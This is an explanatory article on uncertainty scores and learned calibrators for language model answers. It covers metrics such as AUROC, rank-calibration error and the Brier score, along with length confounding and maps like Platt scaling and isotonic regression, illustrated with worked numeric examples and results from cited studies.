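# When learned calibrators improve uncertainty estimates, and when a single uncertainty score is enough

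## What does an uncertainty score do, and what does a calibrator add?

Uncertainty quantification for language models gives each answer an uncertainty score, a single number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Language models produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations, and the wording seldom shows that they are false. A hospital or bank that runs such a model can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, send it to a person, or pass the question to a stronger model. A confidence score should instead be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and negating either score or subtracting it from 1 usually converts it into the other.

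A calibrator is a function fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. It takes an uncertainty score, or a larger set of measurements, and returns an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

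Multiple-choice questions give the simplest score. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax only to the tokens that stand for the options. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, 0.61, and the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses the same abbreviation for maximum sequence probability, the probability of an entire generated answer. Calling that "sequence probability" helps avoid confusion.

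Sequence probability shrinks with every token. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 0.36; an answer twice as long, whose tokens are on average just as probable, has 0.13. Perplexity takes out the effect of length. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, defines it as

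perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ ).

Both answers in the example have a perplexity of 1.41. The lowest possible value is 1, and there is no highest.

Token probabilities have a further weakness. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each wording looks doubtful although both mean the same. Semantic entropy deals with this by drawing several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. A separate model for natural language inference, which classifies whether one text follows from another, does the grouping. In the simple version that Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, set out, P(C) is the share of answers that fall in group C, and

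semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) · log P(C).

If four of five answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50. It is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Other versions weight the groups by token probability instead of counting the answers in each. A related score, SAR ("shifting attention to relevance"), gives more weight to tokens that carry the meaning and to sampled answers that resemble the rest, without sorting answers into hard groups. Despite its name, it needs only token probabilities, not attention weights.

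A user can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. P(True) does this by showing the model its own answer and using the probability of the token "True" as the score. Verbalized confidence is an even cruder method, which prompts the model to write a number and uses that number as the score.

The remaining scores use hidden states or attention weights from inside the network. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token after a given layer, and attention weights set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The Attention Score sums the logarithms of the diagonal entries of the attention matrices, which are the weights that tokens place on themselves. Focus starts with each token's negative log-probability plus the entropy of the distribution at that step. It then adds the uncertainty of earlier tokens in proportion to the attention they receive, and gives more weight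 to names and rare words. EigenScore takes one middle-layer hidden state from each of several sampled answers and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix, so widely scattered answers score high. Density-based scores measure how far a hidden state h lies from the centre μ of a reference set. They usually use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the set's spread in that direction. Its square is (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where Σ is the set's covariance. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes ATRMD, which uses such distances token by token, among the scores it compares.

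| Score | What the model has to run | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | one pass | logits of the options |
| Perplexity | one answer | token probabilities |
| P(True) | one answer and one further pass | token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | one answer, sometimes a follow-up | text |
| Semantic entropy | several answers, plus a grouping model | text, or text and token probabilities |
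| SAR | several answers | token probabilities |
| Attention Score | one answer | attention weights |
| Focus | one answer | attention weights and token probabilities |
| EigenScore | several answers | hidden states |
| Mahalanobis distance | one answer, plus a reference set | hidden states |

The choice of score often depends on what information is available, before quality is considered. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer require no extra generation, but many commercial services do not release those probabilities. Their customers can only compare the text of different answers or ask the model to rate its confidence.

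### Putting answers in order and stating a probability

According to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a good confidence score has two properties. It ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and its value matches the share of answers with that score that are correct, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right.

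Whether a ranking is enough or a probability is needed depends on the use. A team that can check only one answer in ten needs just the ranking, since it will check the most uncertain tenth whatever the exact scores are. But if a wrong answer costs a firm 100 euros and a check costs 10, checking pays whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. The firm then needs a probability for each answer, because a ranking does not show which answers exceed that threshold.

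Many scores cannot be compared directly with the share of answers that are correct. Perplexity and semantic entropy, for example, have no upper limit. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports semantic entropy values above 100 in tests of GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions.

### Six answers, measured

Suppose a model answers six questions with the confidences below and gets three right. The last column gives the error rate if the system answers only the questions down to that row and abstains on (declines to answer) the rest.

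| Confidence | Correctness label | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | right | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 2/5 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 1/2 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in only one of them (0.85 against 0.80), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

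AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among answered questions, averaged over every coverage level (the share of questions answered). Here it is the mean of the last column: (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5 + 1/2) / 6 ≈ 0.247. Lower is better, but even a perfect order gives 0.192 for this model, because the three wrong answers must be included as coverage rises to 100%. AURC therefore reflects the accuracy of the model as well as the quality of the score, so it is safest to compare AURC values only when they come from the same answers.

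The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by setting random order to 0 and perfect order to 1. For the six answers, it is (0.5 − 0.247) / (0.5 − 0.192) ≈ 0.82. Vashurin and colleagues measured PRR with two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Sequence probability scored 0.71 on answers of one or two characters and 0.26 on answers of more than 210 characters, while SAR fell only from 0.67 to 0.52. SAR's extra samples therefore gave no benefit on the shortest answers but helped considerably on the longest ones.

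AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes what share of the retained answers are correct as the system retains more of the correct ones. Random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the overall share of correct answers, which makes the metric easy to misread. In tests by Xu and colleagues with the model Gemma-3-4B on SciQ, a set of science questions, perplexity has an AUPRC of 0.91 but an AUROC of only 0.70 on the same answers.

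All of these measures depend on order alone. The Brier score takes the numbers seriously. It is the mean squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

For the six answers it is about 0.271, and the confident mistake at 0.85 contributes more than any other answer.

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers at that confidence. The six answers have a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the model is overconfident by 0.30. The usual estimate on real data is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. With two bins of three answers each, ECE is again 0.30. With ten bins of equal width, it is 0.35 or 0.38, depending on whether an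 answer at exactly 0.90 goes in the bin above or below. The difference is this large because there are only six answers, but the choice of bins still has some effect with more data.

If we replace all six confidences with 0.50, the model's accuracy, calibration error drops to zero because half the answers are right. The Brier score also improves, from 0.271 to 0.250. But the confidences no longer help us decide which answers to withhold, because they are all the same, and AUROC is 0.5. Eusebi and colleagues give this constant score as their reason for judging methods by AURC instead of ECE.

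Subtracting 0.30 from each confidence instead doesn't change the order, so AUROC stays at 8/9 and AURC at 0.247, while the Brier score falls to 0.181 and the two-bin calibration error to 0.07. A change of scale can therefore correct the probabilities without changing the ranking. It is also possible for a score's probabilities to be exactly right on average even if the score provides no ranking.

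Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Wang and Zhang had models reason through a question and then state their confidence in the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the small model Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 73.2% and a calibration error of 64.3%. It was right 26% of the time and far too confident, but its confidence scores ranked its answers fairly well. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, GPT-5-mini had a lower AUROC of 68.2% but a calibration error of only 1.0%. Its accuracy there was 95.6%, and a model that accurate can be almost perfectly calibrated by stating a confidence of about 0.95 for every answer.

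In the same experiments, Wang and Zhang also drew five responses per question and averaged the confidences within each group of equivalent answers. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, this raised AUROC from 68.2 to 72.7, but it also raised calibration error from 1.0 to 10.8. They attribute the worse calibration to a few stray responses, which pull the average confidence down when the model is nearly always right. The result is an exception, since averaging improved both measures overall across models and datasets, but AUROC alone would not have revealed the worse calibration.

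### What a calibrator is made from

A calibrator needs correctness labels, which mark the model's answers to a set of questions as right or wrong. For multiple choice, comparing the answers with the answer key is enough. Free text is harder to label because word overlap with a reference answer can stay high even when a single "not" reverses the meaning. Overlap is also a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the threshold at which an answer counts as right. Huang and colleagues showed that this choice can change how uncertainty scores rank. In their tests, the negative logarithm of the sequence probability had a lower AUROC than rival scores when the threshold was below 0.2, and the highest when it was above 0.8.

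Many recent experiments use other language models to grade answers. Xu and colleagues first have a model rewrite the answer and the reference as full statements. A second model compares the two and passes the answer if their similarity exceeds 0.8. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then re-examine each answer that failed, and it counts as correct only if both accept it. This procedure accepts paraphrases that a word-overlap measure would reject, but the calibrator is fitted to any grading mistakes as if they were correct labels.

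Papers use the word "calibration" differently. Kang and colleagues apply it to any mapping of scores into a common range, including rescaling the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Vashurin and colleagues call that normalization, which is a better term because rescaling uses no labels, so a rescaled score of 0.8 does not imply that 80% of such answers are right. A calibrator, as defined above, has to learn from labels.

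The simplest calibrator is a one-score map, whose only input is one uncertainty score. The standard examples are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction. A one-score map gives the same estimate to any two answers with the same score. For example, if a correct date and an invented one both have a perplexity of 1.41, they get the same probability.

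A calibrator with many inputs can distinguish answers that have the same uncertainty score if they differ on another input. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, train simple classifiers on several existing scores and the model's record on similar questions. Eusebi and colleagues use a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the answer from a language model's internal activations. Their probe is a logistic regression on MSP and eleven geometric features, which describe the path of the model's internal updates from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues give a set of decision trees three inputs per token: the original confidence and two distances computed from geometric features. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average of several scores and tune the weights on graded answers.

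These designs use very different numbers of labels. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for light tuning, such as choosing how to convert a score to the range from 0 to 1. Vashurin and colleagues reserve 1,000 per dataset. Eusebi and colleagues have 10,000 questions in each dataset and use 65% of them for training and 15% for choosing settings. Mbacke and colleagues argue that the labels are often already available, since nobody should deploy an uncertainty score without first testing it on labeled answers from the same task. That is fair, but labels used to fit a calibrator cannot also be used to test it.

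Published results disagree about how much a learned calibrator helps. Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently outperform the scores they take as inputs, while Xu and colleagues found that fitting a calibrator to a single score often made its ranking worse. When does a learned calibrator improve on the raw score, and when does it change nothing or do harm? When do geometric features of a model's hidden states add information about errors that no single score contains?

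## How can you tell whether a score already tracks error?

An uncertainty score tracks error if answers with higher scores are wrong more often. The direct way to find out is to take a set of graded answers, sort them by score and see how the average grade changes along the way. Huang and colleagues write that average as

reg(u) = E[ A | U = u ],

where U is the uncertainty score and A is the answer's grade. The expression means the average grade of all answers whose uncertainty is exactly u. If the grades are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, reg(u) is the share of right answers at that level. Ideally, reg(u) falls all the way as u rises.

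This describes only averages. If reg(0.1) is 0.95, one in twenty answers with that score is still wrong, and no threshold on the score will separate it from the nineteen correct ones.

When labels are right or wrong and the curve falls everywhere, the function reg turns the score into a probability of being correct and keeps the answers in the same order. Huang and colleagues prove that no other strictly decreasing map gives calibrated probabilities. Where the curve turns upward, a calibrator that is allowed to rise as well as fall can also improve the ranking.

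### Where the line between right and wrong falls

AUROC needs right-or-wrong labels, so it changes with the threshold at which a graded answer counts as right. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested six scores on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, to 11,322 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They graded the answers with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. Raising the threshold moved negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, from behind the other scores to first place.

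Three answers are enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose an exact answer has a Rouge-L of 1, a partial match has 0.5 and a wrong answer has 0. Score X ranks them, from least to most uncertain, as exact, wrong, partial, and score Y ranks them as partial, exact, wrong. With a Rouge-L threshold of 0.2, the exact and partial answers both count as right, so X has an AUROC of 0.5 and Y has 1. With a threshold of 0.8, only the exact answer counts as right, so X has an AUROC of 1 and Y has 0.5.

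The threshold matters more when more answers get grades in the middle of the scale. On TriviaQA, most Rouge-L grades are close to 0 or 1. The grades were much more spread out on Meadow, a dataset on which Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write titles for COVID-19 papers from their abstracts. They see no principled way to choose the threshold. The function reg(u) doesn't need a threshold, because it can average the grades as they are.

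### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues call a score rank-calibrated if, for every value u that it takes,

P( U ≤ u ) = P( reg(U) ≥ reg(u) ).

The left side is the share of answers whose uncertainty is at most u. The right side is the share whose expected correctness is at least reg(u). So an answer among the least uncertain 10% must also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness.

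The Rank-Calibration Error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

RCE = E | P( reg(U′) ≥ reg(U) ) − P( U′ ≤ U ) |.

Here U′ is the score of a second, independently drawn answer, and both probabilities are taken over U′. RCE is 0 if reg(u) is strictly decreasing. If a continuous score is unrelated to correctness, reg(u) is flat and RCE is 0.5. RCE is therefore stricter than requiring that the error rate never fall as the score rises, because it also penalizes flat stretches in reg(u).

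Nobody knows reg(u) exactly, so it takes bins to estimate it. The procedure sorts the answers by uncertainty, cuts them into equal-sized bins and computes the average uncertainty and average grade in each. It then compares every bin with the others. Suppose 400 answers with right-or-wrong labels fill four bins of 100:

| Bin, by rising uncertainty | Share correct | Share of other bins no more uncertain | Share of other bins at least as correct | Gap |
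|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The estimated RCE is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.17. The score makes bin 2 look more reliable than it is and bin 3 look less reliable than it is.

An indication diagram plots the same comparison, with one bar per bin. Each bar's horizontal position is the bin's percentile by uncertainty, and its height is the bin's percentile by average correctness. For a rank-calibrated score, the bars descend along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In the example, the second bar would end below the diagonal and the third would rise above it. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows where along the scale a score goes wrong.

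RCE compares ranks and ignores the size of a reversal. If bin 2 had 74% correct instead of 60%, RCE would still be 0.17, although a difference of one percentage point between bins of 100 answers could easily be chance. Small samples produce more of these chance reversals. With 20 bins, the RCE of NLL for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA was 0.061 when Huang and colleagues used a fifth of the data and 0.038 when they used all of it. All six scores had a higher RCE on the smaller sample, though they describe the estimates as fairly stable. Comparing RCE values is safest when they come from samples of the same size.

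### Which scores passed in 2024

Three of the scores in these experiments are computed from several sampled answers to the same question. A natural language inference model rates how well each pair of answers agrees. Degree is one minus the average agreement. EigV approximates the number of distinct meanings among the answers. Eccentricity measures how widely the answers scatter when the agreement ratings are turned into coordinates. The table gives each score's RCE, where lower is better, with Rouge-L as the grade. SQuAD contains questions about a passage given to the model, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google.

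| Model and dataset | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | EigV | Eccentricity | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.297 | – |
| Llama-2, SQuAD | 0.187 | 0.332 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.359 | – |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.305 | – |
| Llama-2-chat, Natural Questions | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.198 | – |
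| Llama-2-chat, SQuAD | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.239 | – |
| Llama-2-chat, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.141 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Meadow | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.289 |

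With GPT-3.5-turbo, NLL comes closest to rank-calibration on all four datasets. On TriviaQA, however, its rank-calibration error (RCE) is 0.206 with the base version of Llama-2 and 0.024 with the chat version, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about another. RCE also depends on sampling settings. Raising the temperature of GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes the sampled answers more varied, lowered the RCE of degree on TriviaQA from 0.210 to 0.059 but raised that of semantic entropy from 0.050 to 0.104.

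Verbalized confidence did badly, with an RCE of 0.487 on Natural Questions. One possible explanation is that the model's stated confidence barely varied, since a model that states the same confidence for every answer gets an RCE of 0.5.

RCE needs no threshold, but it still depends on the choice of grade. In Huang and colleagues' full table, the RCE of NLL for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA is 0.038 or 0.039 under three of the grades and 0.146 under METEOR, a translation metric that takes word order into account. Under METEOR, degree and EigV both do better than NLL. Huang and colleagues write that the RCE values for TriviaQA are similar under all four grades, ranging from 0.037 to 0.065, but their table lists those values for SQuAD.

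Long texts usually need graded correctness. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied rank-calibration to chest X-ray reports, with a clinical metric as the grade and 20 bins. A report can get most findings right and one wrong, so labeling the whole report right or wrong would discard much of what the metric measures.

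### The same AUROC from different curves

AUROC averages over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so correctly ranked pairs from opposite ends of the scale can hide a reversal in the middle. The next table compares the score from the four-bin example with two others. All three have an overall accuracy of 66%, and answers in the same bin count as tied.

| Percentage correct in bins 1 to 4 | AUROC | RCE |
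|---|---|---|
| 90, 60, 75, 40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 86, 72, 62, 45 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 68, 67, 66, 64 | 0.52 | 0 |

The first two scores have the same AUROC, but only with the second does accuracy keep falling as uncertainty rises. The first score would mislead a team that used it to sort just the middle 200 answers, where its AUROC is 0.41, worse than guessing. The third score is perfectly rank-calibrated but almost useless, because accuracy differs by only four percentage points between its most and least certain answers. A test of a score needs both RCE, which shows whether the accuracy curve falls, and AUROC, which shows roughly how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

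It also matters what other rank measures compare. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) computes the Spearman correlation, which measures whether two quantities rise together, between a model's predicted uncertainty and a set of calibrated target values. A high correlation shows that the model reproduces the targets. Showing that its predictions track mistakes requires correctness labels, which the paper uses for AUROC and calibration error.

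### Monotone overall, but not within a task

Verbalized confidence looks much better in a more recent test. Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, gave twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams. Each model answered every question under three different prompts and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Accuracy was above 90% at the two lowest levels of self-reported uncertainty and fell steadily as uncertainty rose. Newer models may be better at this than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the format also differs, since these models chose among four or five options instead of writing an answer.

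A steady fall in accuracy across a whole benchmark can also come from differences between subjects. In Godoy's results, accuracy was 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. At those accuracies, a model that reported low uncertainty on all 1,275 human sciences questions and high uncertainty on all 759 mathematics questions would have an AUROC of 0.75, even though its score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. Differences between models can have the same effect, since overall accuracy on these exams ranged from 60.5% to 94.6%.

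The direction can even reverse within every subject, a pattern that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this made-up example, accuracy falls with uncertainty overall and rises with it in both subjects:

| Subject | Right at low uncertainty | Right at high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| History | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 60 of 100 (60%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Both | 960 of 1,100 (87%) | 745 of 1,100 (68%) |

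A school that used this model only for mathematics would withhold the better answers and show the worse ones. Estimating reg(u) separately for each task would reveal such cases, but it requires many labels. Five tasks with twenty bins each and 100 answers per bin require 10,000 labels.

### Length as a confounder

Answer length can distort the comparison even within one task. Length is a confounder if it affects the grade and also affects the uncertainty score for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to several uncertainty scores as a function of answer length, using Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 examples per dataset. On German-to-English translation, the score based on sequence probability rose with length (slope 0.445 on rescaled axes). Perplexity and average entropy per token fell slightly (slopes −0.076 and −0.113),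 even though both are divided by length to remove its effect.

Whether a score should change with length depends on whether longer answers really are worse. In translation, quality depends on length, but the effect is small. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues call translation quality largely independent of length and say that most of the slopes they measured for it were not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes in their table have a p-value below 0.05. The steepest quality slope is −0.176, while the slopes for sequence probability with Llama on the same kind of task are mostly above 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell with length, with a slope of −0.277 for Llama, probably because harder problems need longer solutions. On XSum, where the model summarizes news articles, quality rose slightly with length.

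Their correction fits a line û that predicts the uncertainty score from length alone, and subtracts it:

corrected score = u − û.

The remainder measures how uncertain an answer is compared with other answers of the same length. This step needs no correctness labels. For tasks where quality changes with length, the method also uses graded answers to fit a second line, q̂, which predicts quality from length, and subtracts that too. On GSM8K, q̂ is lower for long solutions, so subtracting it restores some of their uncertainty.

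The results fit this account of length. In translation, the correction raised the prediction-rejection ratio of sequence probability by an average of 0.09 with the quality metric COMET. On GSM8K, it did not improve sequence probability, because long solutions there contain more mistakes and the raw score already ranked them as more uncertain. Perplexity, which had rated long solutions as more certain, improved by 0.09. The correction hardly changed a score based on the similarity of sampled answers, which had depended little on length. The correction assumes a linear relationship between uncertainty and length, which may not suit tasks where uncertainty changes direction as the text gets longer.

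Length can affect the grade too. Suppose the reference is "Roberta Flack" and a model replies "The female artist who sang both of those songs was Roberta Flack". The reply is correct, but it gets only 0.29 on the common F1 version of Rouge-L, which combines the share of the reference that the answer covers with the share of the answer that matches. A threshold of 0.5 therefore marks it wrong. Sequence probability also tends to assign high uncertainty to such a long sentence, so the grading mistake makes this uncertainty score look better at detecting errors.

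In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) use the term "mutual bias" for grading errors that are related to the uncertainty score. These errors can make AUROC systematically too high or too low, and more data will not fix it. Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favouring any method. The researchers tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading, on four datasets and four models, and the ranking of the methods changed with the way of grading. Answer length, in words or characters, did about as well as real methods when used as an uncertainty score and graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when language models judged the answers.

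Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the judge models agreed with them best. This is good evidence that much of the apparent success of length came from how the answers were graded, at least for questions with a single short answer. Grading may not explain the reversal that Huang and colleagues found, because the Rouge formula they give divides only by the length of the reference, so extra words in the answer would not lower the grade.

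Rank-calibration does not protect against mutual bias. The function reg(u) averages the grades it is given, so if those grades penalize long answers, reg(u) will fall as u rises for any score that increases with length. A shared metric can also cause this bias. In the radiology work, Wang and colleagues compute uncertainty by using a clinical metric to compare a report with other samples from the same model. If the same metric then grades the report against the reference, its mistakes can affect both the uncertainty score and the grade. Santilli and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one language model both to judge answers and to estimate uncertainty, and they recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it for a new task.

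## What can a learned map of a single score improve?

A one-score map can correct probabilities that are too high or too low. It can improve the ranking of answers only if reg(u), the average correctness at uncertainty u, increases over some range of u. The formulas below use confidence c, so the directions are reversed for an uncertainty score.

### Five ways to fit the map

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, w and b. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, write it as

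c′ = σ( w · logit(c) + b ),

where logit(c) = log( c / (1 − c) ) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) undoes the logit. The slope w spreads the confidences out or squeezes them together, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting means choosing the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable, which is ordinary logistic regression. The curve rises everywhere if w is positive. If high confidence happens to go with more mistakes in the sample, w comes out negative and the map reverses the whole order. Two numbers need few labels. With 100 labels, the standard error of the overall accuracy is already at most five percentage points.

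Isotonic regression drops the S shape and requires only that the curve never fall as confidence rises. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by confidence, from lowest to highest, and start with each answer's own label (0 or 1) as its estimate.
2. Find two neighbours where the estimate falls, and replace both with their average.
3. If the new block is now lower than the block before it, merge those two as well, weighting by the number of answers.
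4. Stop when no estimate is lower than the one before it.

The result is a step function, which can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot but needs more labels because each step depends only on the answers in it. The steps at the ends are the least reliable. If the five most confident answers in the sample all happen to be right, their estimated probability of being right is exactly 1.

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins and assigns every answer in a bin the share of that bin's labeled answers that were correct. These shares can fall as well as rise as confidence increases. More bins require more labels. With 100 labels in a bin whose true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of four percentage points, so ten such bins require 1,000 labels.

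Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature T, and divides every logit by it before the softmax. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, give the new confidence as

p̂ = max softmax( z / T ),

where z is the list of logits. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The model's choice stays the same because dividing by T does not change which logit is largest. One number needs even fewer labels than Platt scaling does, but it also corrects less. With only two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with w = 1/T and b = 0, so it can pull a confidence of 0.83 toward 0.5 but never below it.

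Boosted trees are the most flexible of the five. Each tree splits the answers at a few thresholds and assigns a value to each group. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final estimate is their sum. With one score as the only input, the result is a step function that can rise or fall anywhere, much like histogram binning with learned bin edges. Boosted trees therefore need at least as many labels as binning does, plus separate labels to decide when to stop adding trees. Many software libraries have an option that prevents the curve from falling, which makes the trees behave more like isotonic regression.

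The table shows three of these maps applied to the six answers from the opening section. Platt scaling gives w ≈ 3.0 and b ≈ −4.6, and the histogram has two bins of three answers each.

| Raw confidence | Label | Platt | Isotonic | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.98 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.87 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
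| 0.70 | wrong | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.03 | 0 | 0.33 |

The Brier score falls from 0.271 to 0.136 with Platt scaling, 0.083 with isotonic regression and 0.222 with the two bins. These figures overstate the improvement, especially for isotonic regression, because the maps were fitted and tested on the same six labels. Two examples are too few to show that an answer with a confidence of 0.90 is certain to be right.

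Temperature scaling does worse here if we treat each confidence as coming from a choice between two options. The best T is about 2.5, and the new confidences run from 0.54 to 0.76 and average 0.65, although only half the answers are right.

### Why a strictly increasing map cannot change the ranking

If a map g is strictly increasing, then g(c₁) > g(c₂) exactly when c₁ > c₂. AUROC only counts which answer in each pair has the higher confidence, so it stays the same. AURC depends on which answers remain when the system keeps the most confident one, two, three and so on, and g doesn't change those either. In the table above, Platt scaling changes every number but leaves AUROC at 0.89.

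For abstention, a threshold of t on the raw confidences withholds the same answers as a threshold of g(t) on the calibrated ones. The calibrated threshold is easier to choose because calibrated confidences estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a library wants to withhold answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. A threshold of 0.5 withholds none of the six answers when applied to the raw confidences, but after Platt scaling it withholds the three with the lowest confidence. A raw threshold of 0.83 would have given the same result, but the library would have needed labels to find it.

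Calibration error can disappear entirely in the process, because reg(u) is itself an order-preserving map to calibrated probabilities when it falls steadily.

### The best order that one score allows

Could a cleverer map of the same score produce a better ranking? Take two answers with different scores, and let r₁ and r₂ be the average correctness at those scores. If the labels are independent, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is r₁(1 − r₂), and the chance of the opposite is (1 − r₁)r₂. The difference is

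r₁(1 − r₂) − (1 − r₁)r₂ = r₁ − r₂.

Ranking the answer with the higher r first therefore puts a correct answer ahead of an incorrect one more often than the reverse. This holds for every pair of scores, so sorting by average correctness gives the highest AUROC that any function of the score can reach.

The same order is best for abstention. If a system may answer only half of its questions, it makes the fewest mistakes by answering those with the highest average correctness. If reg(u) falls steadily, these are the questions with the lowest uncertainty, so ranking by the raw score is already optimal at every coverage level.

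This result assumes unlimited answers from the same source. With a finite sample, a flexible map can only match that order or disturb it. Suppose two neighbouring groups of answers have true accuracies of 75% and 65%. The worse group will look better about one time in five with 20 labels in each group, and about one time in eighty with 200. Ranking these two groups correctly gives an AUROC of 0.56 within them. If the sample reverses their order, an unconstrained map that follows the sample lowers the AUROC to 0.44, isotonic regression pools the groups and lowers it to 0.50, and Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves it at 0.56.

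### When accuracy goes back up

The exception is a score with a real reversal, where accuracy rises over part of the range as uncertainty increases. Suppose 300 answers fill three equal bins, from low to high uncertainty, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones form 20,000 right-wrong pairs.

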